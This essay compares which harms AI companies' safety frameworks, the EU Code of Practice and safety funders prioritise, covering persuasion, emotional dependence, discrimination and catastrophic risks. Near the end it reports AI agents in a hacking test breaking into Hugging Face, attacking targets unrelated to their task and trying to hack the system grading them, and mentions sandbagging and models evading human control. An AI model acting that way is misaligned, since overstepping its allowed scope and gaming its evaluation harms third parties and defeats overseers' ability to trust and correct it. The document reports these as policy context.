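No OpenAI model had a Critical rating in any category until 2026. In August, the company found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for the company's latest models. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the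 monitored models by roughly 20 per cent. In September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

The threshold was only part of the reason for the delay. The two-week pause came shortly after OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Read literally, the framework calls for a halt to further development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI paused only some training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Still, OpenAI delayed its flagship product during a close race, partly because of a harm listed in its framework. The framework would not require a delay for a model that made its users dependent or treated job applicants unfairly.

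### How persuasion left the list

The trial version OpenAI published in 2023 had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to act and survive without human help. It also reserved a place for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers nobody had yet identified.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The April 2025 version of the framework tracks capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which models speed up AI research so much that people may lose control of it.

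| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using tools from about 2021 |
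| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can stop it once the outcome occurs |

A danger that doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria can still become a "research category", for which the company promises to develop threat models and better tests. The five research categories include sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance on tests) and nuclear and radiological weapons.

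OpenAI gave persuasion neither status. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", pointing to its definition of severe harm but not saying which criteria they failed. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards and state laws for labelling the origin of media. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

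OpenAI removed the threshold in its safety framework at which manipulation could stop a release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change for Fortune under a headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The headline describes the framework fairly, although the company continued to police manipulation.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was thinking only of mundane, reversible persuasion, and that persuasion will not stay mundane and reversible as models improve. The post also objects to the loss of the "unknown unknowns" category. OpenAI now proposes to revise the framework when a new danger becomes known, which the post argues defeats the purpose of preparing for dangers nobody has identified. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* focuses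 on the company's commitments under the remaining categories. It points out that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities, and that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons suggests that it left persuasion out of its tracked and research categories because of severity and reversibility, probably not because of difficulty of measurement. The company stopped tracking nuclear capabilities because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting, but it kept them as a research category because they could be exceptionally severe. It could have done the same with persuasion if measurement had been the obstacle. Persuasion is also much easier to study. OpenAI had been testing for it, and in 2024 had rated the written persuasion of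 its GPT-4o model as just inside the "medium" band.

### Four harms against the five criteria

OpenAI has not published an assessment of any harm criterion by criterion, so the entries below are a reading of its definitions.

| Criterion | Biological weapons | Persuasion | Emotional dependence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Measurable | Mostly | Partly | Poorly, before release | Yes |
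| Severe | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Net new | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Mostly no |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Mostly no | Mostly no | Mostly no |

Biological weapons easily meet the criteria. The causal path is short. A model helps someone fix a failed laboratory procedure, and that person releases a pathogen. OpenAI tests a model's knowledge of five stages, from initial idea to release. Its framework puts the possible toll of a new agent in the millions, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it starts to spread. Measurement is the weakest point, because a model's correct answers about laboratory work do not prove that a novice could do the work.

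Persuasion does not clearly meet the severity criterion. A propaganda campaign could start a war or a massacre, but only through the choices of many people, and an analyst would struggle to say how much of the harm to attribute to the model. Governments also ran influence operations long before 2021. But the criterion for new harms also counts an old outcome at a new scale or a lower cost, so one person running a campaign that used to need a large staff might well qualify. The last criterion is the hardest to meet because opinions change slowly and opponents can respond, though an election won by deceit is difficult to undo.

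Emotional dependence most clearly fails the criteria of measurability and speed, because it builds up over months of use and tests before release can't detect it. The company can also change the product once it notices a problem, although the families who have sued over suicides would object that an update can't undo a death.

Emotional dependence could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers grave injury to thousands of people but does not require that it happen in a single event. If a chatbot had a billion users and one in 100,000 suffered grave injury because of it, 10,000 people would be injured, enough to meet the definition. Nobody knows the real rate, and it is difficult to attribute an individual's breakdown to a chatbot.

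Discrimination, by contrast, is not on the list, even though it is among the easiest of these harms to measure. Researchers have tested models for bias for years. The harm is not new, since employers rejected applicants for their race or sex long before language models existed. It can also be remedied, because a court can order compensation and a developer can retrain a model.

The severity bar is also poorly suited to discrimination because it counts only casualties and financial losses, not violations of an applicant's right to equal treatment. If biased screening cost ten million workers $2,000 a year each, the losses would total $20 billion a year and take a decade to reach $200 billion.

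The criteria therefore tend to exclude harms that accumulate and harms that AI makes easier or more common without making them new. They also give more weight to a bad worst case than to a high expected toll, because a danger qualifies if the path to it is plausible, even if it is unlikely. A harm certain to injure 900 people a year does not meet the threshold, while a danger with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people does, though its expected toll is 100 deaths a year. There are reasons to give catastrophes extra weight, since a society may not recover from one, but this is a value judgement, and the criteria include it without a supporting argument.

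The difficulty of measuring a harm explains little of the neglect here, although it is often offered as an innocent explanation. It could help explain why emotional dependence is neglected, but discrimination can be measured, and OpenAI made nuclear weapons a research category even though that risk is hard to measure.

### The lists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. A company representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new tests for harmful manipulation, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

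Google DeepMind (2026) later described such an experiment. The researchers recorded what participants believed, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two AI groups, one with explicit steering of the model and one without. Afterwards they measured beliefs again and observed what people did. They assessed how well manipulation worked and how readily a model attempted it. This kind of experiment weakens any claim that persuasion is impossible to measure, though it can't show whether a model could swing an election.

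Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and harm on a severe scale could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It concludes that costly extra security for the model would not be justified, because this harm unfolds more slowly than others and society can defend itself. Google DeepMind thus treats slowness and reversibility as reasons to list a harm with lighter protection, whereas OpenAI's criteria treat them as reasons to leave it off the list.

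Google DeepMind defines manipulation as misuse, which requires someone who sets out to cause harm. When a lonely user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot, no one has set out to harm them, so the definition excludes this dependence even if the chatbot's charming replies caused it.

Version 3.1 also added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is "significant but not severe". So far the company has set them only for CBRN weapons and for models that might evade human control, both of which the framework already covered. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports the new tier but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

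Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is narrower. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, concerns harms on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for new ones, for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and for automated research in fields such as AI itself. It sets no thresholds for cyberattacks or manipulation.

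| Harm | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Threshold | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Threshold | None |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Threshold | None |
| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Exploratory threshold | None |
| Automated or accelerated AI research | Tracked | Two thresholds | Threshold |
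| Models that evade or undermine human control | Research categories | Lower-tier threshold | Threshold |
| Emotional dependence | None | None | None |
| Discrimination | None | None | None |

Companies' risk frameworks differ more than one would expect given their shared focus on catastrophic risk. OpenAI delayed a model because of its hacking ability, yet Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for hacking. Companies selling similar products evidently have some freedom in which harms they list, but none has added emotional dependence or discrimination.

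Listing a harm in Anthropic's policy also commits the company to less than it once did. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to making its own models acceptably safe whatever its rivals did. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay its most advanced models, if necessary, when it has a clear lead or has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. It argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

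### How the European Code came to name four risks

Companies wrote these lists for themselves, but independent experts led the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice, and companies, academics and civil-society groups commented on successive versions. The Code sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet the AI Act's requirement to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signing it is voluntary, but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

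The draft of November 2024 named six systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The December draft still included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory would have to assess. In March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to a separate list of risks that companies could consider. That left four compulsory risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The final Code, published in July 2025, kept these four.

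The drafters based their case on the Act's definition of a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They argued that because the duty applies only to the most capable models, it should cover the dangers that those models' extra capability creates. A strong model might guide someone through making a pathogen, which a weak model cannot do, but both can reject female applicants equally readily. By this reasoning, discrimination is a real harm of AI but is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

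Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the European Commission in March 2025, objecting that it was undemocratic to use a code to narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed. They warned that doing so would create legal uncertainty, and argued that the Act obliges the largest developers to deal with risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Civil-society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, also complained that an optional list lets each developer decide whether its own model threatens anyone's rights.

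Both the drafters and the legislators could find support in the Act. Its definition of systemic risk requires a link to high-impact capabilities, but it also refers to a model's reach and to negative effects on fundamental rights. The preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks from such models, but a preamble guides interpretation without creating duties of its own, which helps the drafters. The reference to reach helps the legislators, because if thousands of employers build their hiring tools on one model, its bias affects far more applicants than the bias of a little-used model would.

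The drafters' argument, if read strictly, would also count against making manipulation a compulsory harm, because small, old models can write propaganda. The drafters could answer that a highly capable model manipulates better because it can adapt to each person over a long conversation. But a capable model may also discriminate in ways that are harder to detect, for instance by inferring someone's ethnicity from small clues. The line between compulsory and optional harms seems to depend partly on judgements about severity, not only on capability.

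The final text makes some concessions to the legislators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a signatory follows a structured process to compile a list of systemic risks, looking at their nature and at what in the model might cause them. The list must always include the four specified risks. The categories a company has to consider include fundamental rights, so it cannot ignore discrimination, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. For every risk it identifies, it must develop scenarios of how the harm could happen. The Code also asks for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, which partly serves the purpose of the "unknown unknowns" category that OpenAI dropped.

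The Code also treats speed and reversibility differently from OpenAI. Its appendix lists them among several features that can contribute to a risk being systemic, so a slow harm can still qualify. As written, the Code could therefore cover emotional dependence, since public health is another category companies must consider.

### Manipulation returns in the compliance documents

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the European Code and California's law on frontier AI. It lists four risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed manipulation from its earlier framework 13 months before, but included it in the new one because the European Code, which the company had agreed to follow, required it.

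The document that brought manipulation back describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may deal with influence operations better than tests before release. This is partly reasonable, since a coordinated campaign can consist of thousands of individually harmless posts, and only someone watching the accounts could see the pattern. But without tiers, no test result on manipulation would count as passing a threshold. OpenAI (2026) adds that the Preparedness Framework, which omits manipulation, remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

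Anthropic also keeps two lists. Its compliance framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. Anthropic announced the framework in a December 2025 post about the Californian law, but the post's summary left out manipulation. The company's voluntary policy still has no threshold for manipulation or cyberattacks.

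Two of the three companies list manipulation only where they give the law as the reason, which is fairly direct evidence that regulation can lead a developer to list a harm when conviction and commercial interest have not. Google DeepMind is harder to classify because it added manipulation to its main framework two months after the final Code appeared but attributed the addition to its own research.

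The evidence also shows the limits of leaving companies to identify further systemic risks themselves. The Code invites them to do so, but OpenAI's compliance document names only the four compulsory risks, and so does Anthropic's description of its own compliance document. Neither text explains why the company left out discrimination, though both companies may have considered it and rejected it for good reasons.

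The Californian law also narrows which harms count, by excluding those spread across many separate users. In its compliance document, OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. These thresholds are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, which are thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. But the 10,000 injured people in the earlier example would meet only the Preparedness Framework's threshold, because their injuries would not come from a single incident.

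Companies' voluntary frameworks have also influenced the law. GovAI describes them as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, found that all the policies in its original survey used capability thresholds, and the Code now has a similar provision. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for frontier developers in four risk categories, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Legislators who use the frameworks as a model are therefore less likely to cover harms that the first frameworks left out.

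### The case for a short list

OpenAI defends its high bar as a way to give the most severe risks "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its societal impacts research. Google DeepMind likewise refers other risks to Google's wider safety practices.

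There is a good argument for this. Testing and monitoring are expensive, as OpenAI's experience with Astra showed, and a company that had to stop a release over any of 30 harms would probably either never release anything or learn to explain the results away. Being able to delay a launch matters most for harms that nobody can repair afterwards. A developer that discovers bias in a model can correct it the next month, but it can't undo an epidemic that the model helped to start.

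The argument assumes that developers do concentrate effort on the harms their frameworks list. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report was right, OpenAI no longer had a dedicated team even for the listed harms, though their thresholds still applied.

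It also assumes that somebody else looks after the rest, which is most reasonable for discrimination. Many countries outlaw discrimination in hiring and lending, and the AI Act has separate rules for AI systems used for either. But much of this law applies to the employer or the bank, which cannot inspect the model's training and so depends on what the developer discloses. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were disclosing less.

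For persuasion, OpenAI named specific policies and investigators, and it has some reason to think that these suit the problem better than a test before release. But these measures have no published standard for failure. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and what it did next, but they have no agreed level of manipulation for judging when the company should have acted and did not.

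The defence is weakest for emotional dependence. No long-established body of law covers it the way anti-discrimination law covers unfair hiring, and the team responsible would have to argue against a feature that keeps customers.

A company could keep its list of catastrophic risks short and still publish thresholds for other harms that trigger something milder than a halt. For example, it might commit to changing a product within a month if more than a stated share of users showed signs of dependence. Google DeepMind's lower tier shows that a framework can include thresholds of different weight. Extending that tier to slower harms would somewhat limit the company's freedom but take little away from the work on pathogens.

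## How funders choose which harms to pay for

The largest funders of AI safety research pay mostly for work on the same few catastrophic risks that some companies limit their frameworks to. The funders chose these risks by a method unrelated to selling AI. A company that limits its framework this way assumes that someone else will address the remaining harms, and foundations and governments are the obvious candidates because they don't sell chatbots.

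### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. Its funders often compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, developed the method around 2013 in a project that grew into the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in 2014:

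good done per extra dollar = I × T × N

Importance (I) is the good done by solving 1 per cent of the problem. Tractability (T) is the percentage of the problem that a 1 per cent increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness (N) is the percentage by which one more dollar increases the resources, so it is high when few people are paying for the work.

The figures below are invented. They compare emotional dependence on chatbots to a pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help, over the next ten years. A healthy year is a year of life in good health.

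| | Engineered pandemic | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 6 million healthy years (a 1% chance of losing 600 million) | 2 million healthy years |
| Importance: healthy years saved per 1% of the problem solved | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more resources | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Current spending | $200 million | $10 million |
| Neglectedness: % more resources from $1 million | 0.5 | 10 |
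| **Healthy years saved per $1 million** | **9,000** | **20,000** |

Emotional dependence ranks higher because it receives so little money. But if the chance of the pandemic is 5 per cent instead of 1, the same $1 million spent on pandemic risk saves 45,000 healthy years. The ranking reverses at a little over 2 per cent, and nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely.

Whether the funder counts future people matters even more. Suppose the chance is again 1 per cent, and that one such pandemic in 1,000 would kill everyone. If the funder counts only the 8 billion people now alive, with 40 years left each, the pandemic figure rises to about 14,000 and emotional dependence still ranks higher. If the funder also counts 100 billion people who would otherwise have been born and lived for 70 years, the figure rises to about 119,000. This further increase comes entirely from the funder's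 view that preventing a life from starting is a loss.

*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* observes that effective altruists tend to choose broad causes by importance, while disputes within a cause are about tractability. This is partly because estimates of importance vary more than budgets do. Budgets for two harms might differ by a factor of 100, but estimates of their importance can differ by a factor of millions once future generations are counted.

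*Against neglectedness* argues that neglectedness gets too much weight. Favoring neglected problems assumes diminishing returns, where early money does more good than later money, but some projects achieve almost nothing until they are complete. Half a proof that a model is safe may be worth nothing, so a tiny budget could be a reason not to fund a problem. The essay also argues that even a brief look at a problem is better evidence than a rule of thumb about how crowded the field is.

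Coefficient Giving considers more than scores when it chooses what to fund. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes an aim of having the last dollar spent in each area do equal good, but acknowledges that many of Coefficient's best grants came from recruiting a founder to start something new. Coefficient also divides its money between worldviews. A funder that fully accepted the 119,000 figure would give nothing to fight malaria, but Coefficient and its main donors have committed $4.5 billion to global health charities for 2026 to 2028, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026).

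### Rights and the people affected

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, cares more about who makes decisions about AI. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* states that the communities most affected by AI "should have the greatest say" in its future. In Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the director of Ford's technology programme calls for building fundamental rights into how people design and use AI.

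A funder that thinks in terms of rights can support work on discrimination, even though discrimination fits poorly with the severity criteria in company frameworks. The funder doesn't have to show that biased hiring does more total damage than a pandemic would. On this view, the applicant has been wronged, and a larger benefit to somebody else doesn't cancel that.

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for projects on education, labour and the arts in which the people most affected set the goals and lead the work. For example, workers might challenge AI surveillance at their workplace, or a group that developers overlook might design its own tests. Projects that are mainly research and do not advance community leadership and action are not eligible.

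These criteria can also miss harms. People can only lead work on a harm they have noticed, and a doctor who is slowly losing a skill may not realise it. People who are not yet born cannot lead work at all. The open call covers only communities in the United States, so data labellers in Kenya could not lead an eligible project, although few groups fit the principle better. Counting everyone's welfare equally at least directs attention abroad. ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient call worth $10–30 million on AI and wellbeing, with particular attention to people in low- and middle-income countries.

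### Who pays, and how much

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists 11 funders. Its figures total roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The table adds Humanity AI and the British government's main research fund in this area.

| Funder | Latest amounts | What it pays for |
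|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $400 million on AI safety in 2025, perhaps $1 billion in 2026 | Technical research, policy and training |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million in 2025, perhaps $350 million in 2026 | AI safety, largely through advice to wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 million so far for all causes, perhaps $250 million for AI safety in 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people |
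| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million in 2025, about $30 million in 2026 | Mostly extinction risk from AI |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, culture, labour and security |
| Alignment Project (UK) | More than £27 million | Research on alignment |

Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supplied nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total. Its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient explains that better models had made safety experiments more tractable, so money and people became the main bottlenecks. The $1 billion forecast for 2026 may be too high, since the same letter warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

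Humanity AI's $500 million, announced in MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, averages $100 million a year across five broad areas. It includes separate grants from the ten foundations and a pooled fund, which has awarded $8 million to 12 organisations and set aside $10 million for the open call. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which received $500,000, has helped data labellers publish accounts of their own work. The coalition's annual average is less than a fifth of the bulletin's 2025 total for AI safety. However, other foundations also pay for work on present-day harms, and the bulletin does not include them.

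Government programmes often have private partners. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and backers that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to the project in February 2026. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Amazon each promised up to $10 million in 2019 for research on fairness in AI, and in 2023 the agency and Open Philanthropy opened a $20 million programme on safe machine learning. Amazon had no part in selecting the fairness grants, but a partner that helps choose a programme's subject still influences what gets studied. In these two American programmes, Amazon chose to fund research on a present-day harm, while Open Philanthropy chose long-term safety.

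### Fortunes made from AI

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the team responsible for the foundation's AI safety grants. The foundation's interest in young people brings it close to the issue of emotional dependence on AI, which most safety funders do not fund work on. The foundation also pays for wider use of AI. *Applications open for People-First AI Fund (United States)* (fundsforNGOs, 2026) describes $50 million in funding for American nonprofits that use AI in community services, culture and public-interest media.

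Anthropic's founders and staff may soon be larger donors. The company's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The pledge is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and its value depends on the share price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

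About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation-matching programme, but it is unclear how much of their money goes to AI safety. Some AI workers have other priorities. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes gifts they made, after a popular podcast, to improve the lives of farm animals.

Anthropic also plans a Public Benefit Fund with 5 per cent of its shares, about $75 billion at the opening valuation. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that research on AI safety and interpretability will stay inside the company because it has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. This is an unusually frank statement of the commercial case for safety research. The fund could pay for other things, such as help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, which suggests a way to support work on harms that offers no financial return. But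 Anthropic will own the fund outright, so it is not yet clear whether the fund would pay for research that embarrasses the company.

Funders with no formal link to a developer may still depend on the AI industry's success. *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (Against Malaria Foundation, 2026) shows that Coefficient has a financial interest in AI. Chen (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026) asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. He suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are heavily exposed to such a fall.

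Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on the value of those same companies. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A crash in AI companies' value would threaten the amount of funding, but an effect on which topics get funded is harder to find. Investors in AI have a reason to prefer research that makes models safer over campaigns to stop building them, yet the stated priorities of Tallinn, one such investor, include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

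### Money, computing power and jobs in universities

Companies also influence university research directly. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared technology companies' support for universities with that of tobacco companies. It examined the funding of computer-science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and found that more than half of the AI professors with traceable funding had received money from large technology companies. The study did not test whether the professors with company money studied different harms from the others.

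Industry probably has more influence than grants over which harms get attention. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, found that about 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. It also found that companies built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010. According to Stanford University's AI Index, which covers a broader group of models, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024.

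A student who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to choose a thesis that developers will value, even if no company has paid for it. A professor without a large computing budget may accept free credits to run a company's model. The credits are enough to test the model for hallucinations, but a study of emotional dependence would need records of real conversations, which the credits don't include.

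Funders now also compete with AI companies for staff. Coefficient Giving says some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at those companies. Funders also pay to train people for such jobs. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each, and its alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies.

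### Filling the gaps or following the companies

If funders correct for what companies neglect, their money should go mainly to areas where companies do little research. This is true to some extent for research methods. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three leading developers on limiting the damage a misaligned model could do, and Redwood developed much of that field with support from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* now invites founders to take on AI safety problems that "no one owns".

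The funders' choice of harms looks much more like the companies' own. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are prominent in both company frameworks and the programmes of the largest safety funders. Coefficient's funding call on AI in poorer countries is worth at most $30 million, or 7.5 per cent of what Coefficient spent on AI safety in 2025.

The neglectedness factor should steer funders away from harms that companies already cover, but its effect is limited. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on each harm, so funders have to guess how neglected it is. And if humanity's survival is at stake, a funder can reasonably think that even well-staffed subjects are badly underfunded. Two organisations that fear the same catastrophe will fund similar work even if neither has undue influence over the other.

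The timing also counts against the idea that funders copied the companies. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, before Anthropic existed and when OpenAI was just starting, and it granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Olson notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, explained his charitable giving in a 2010 guest post for GiveWell's blog. The funders and some of the founders belonged to the same small community before there was much money in AI. This supports the view that they share priorities out of conviction. It also makes the funders a weaker check on the companies, because people who share assumptions are likely to overlook the same things.

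Humanity AI funds work on harms that developers neglect, though with less money, and its open call leaves little room for pure research. A five-year study of lonely chatbot users would therefore struggle to find a sponsor. The study lacks the worst-case scenario that attracts funders focused on catastrophe, and lonely people are unlikely to organise themselves to lead it. The OpenAI Foundation might pay for it if the users were young, but the funder would then own the product being studied.

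### Critics have sponsors too

Research that criticises AI companies also depends on funders with a point of view. Strauss and colleagues name their funders. The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* offers €2 million for "narrative strategies" to counter the industry's influence on how people understand AI, with a focus on data centres, jobs and young people's lives. An applicant who suspected that data centres do little harm would be unlikely to win a grant. The Ford Foundation likewise says some of Humanity AI's money pays for research and storytelling that "make the case" for an industry that serves people as well as profit.

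Both camps also pay for journalism. Humanity AI gave the Pulitzer Center $500,000 to help reporters cover AI, and a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement plans to spend $10 million on AI coverage, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026).

A sponsor's preferences justify checking a study's methods, but not dismissing its results. For example, any reader can use the counts that Strauss and colleagues published to correct their post's misreading of the 4 per cent figure. Outsiders cannot do the same for a study that a company never published.

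## How companies and their critics frame AI risk

Warnings about AI, like research, have sponsors and people who benefit from them. In September 2026, a national debate broke out in the United States over who benefits. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that AI like their own could soon cause catastrophic damage, and asked for outside testing and slower development. President Donald Trump called the danger a hoax. Other critics agreed that AI does harm, but accused the companies of focusing on the wrong harms, or of using the warnings to advertise their products or seek rules that favor them.

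The argument affects developer attention because people who see the danger differently ask for different laws. A legislator who fears runaway AI agents will want companies to test for them before release. One who thinks companies mistreat their customers will want courts to award damages, which could also cover emotional dependence and discrimination.

### Three weeks in September

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic early in the month after three years there. He wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wanted a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's alignment science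 team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

The posts followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents. The worst was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave that attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

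He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access their employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a slower pace the same weekend.

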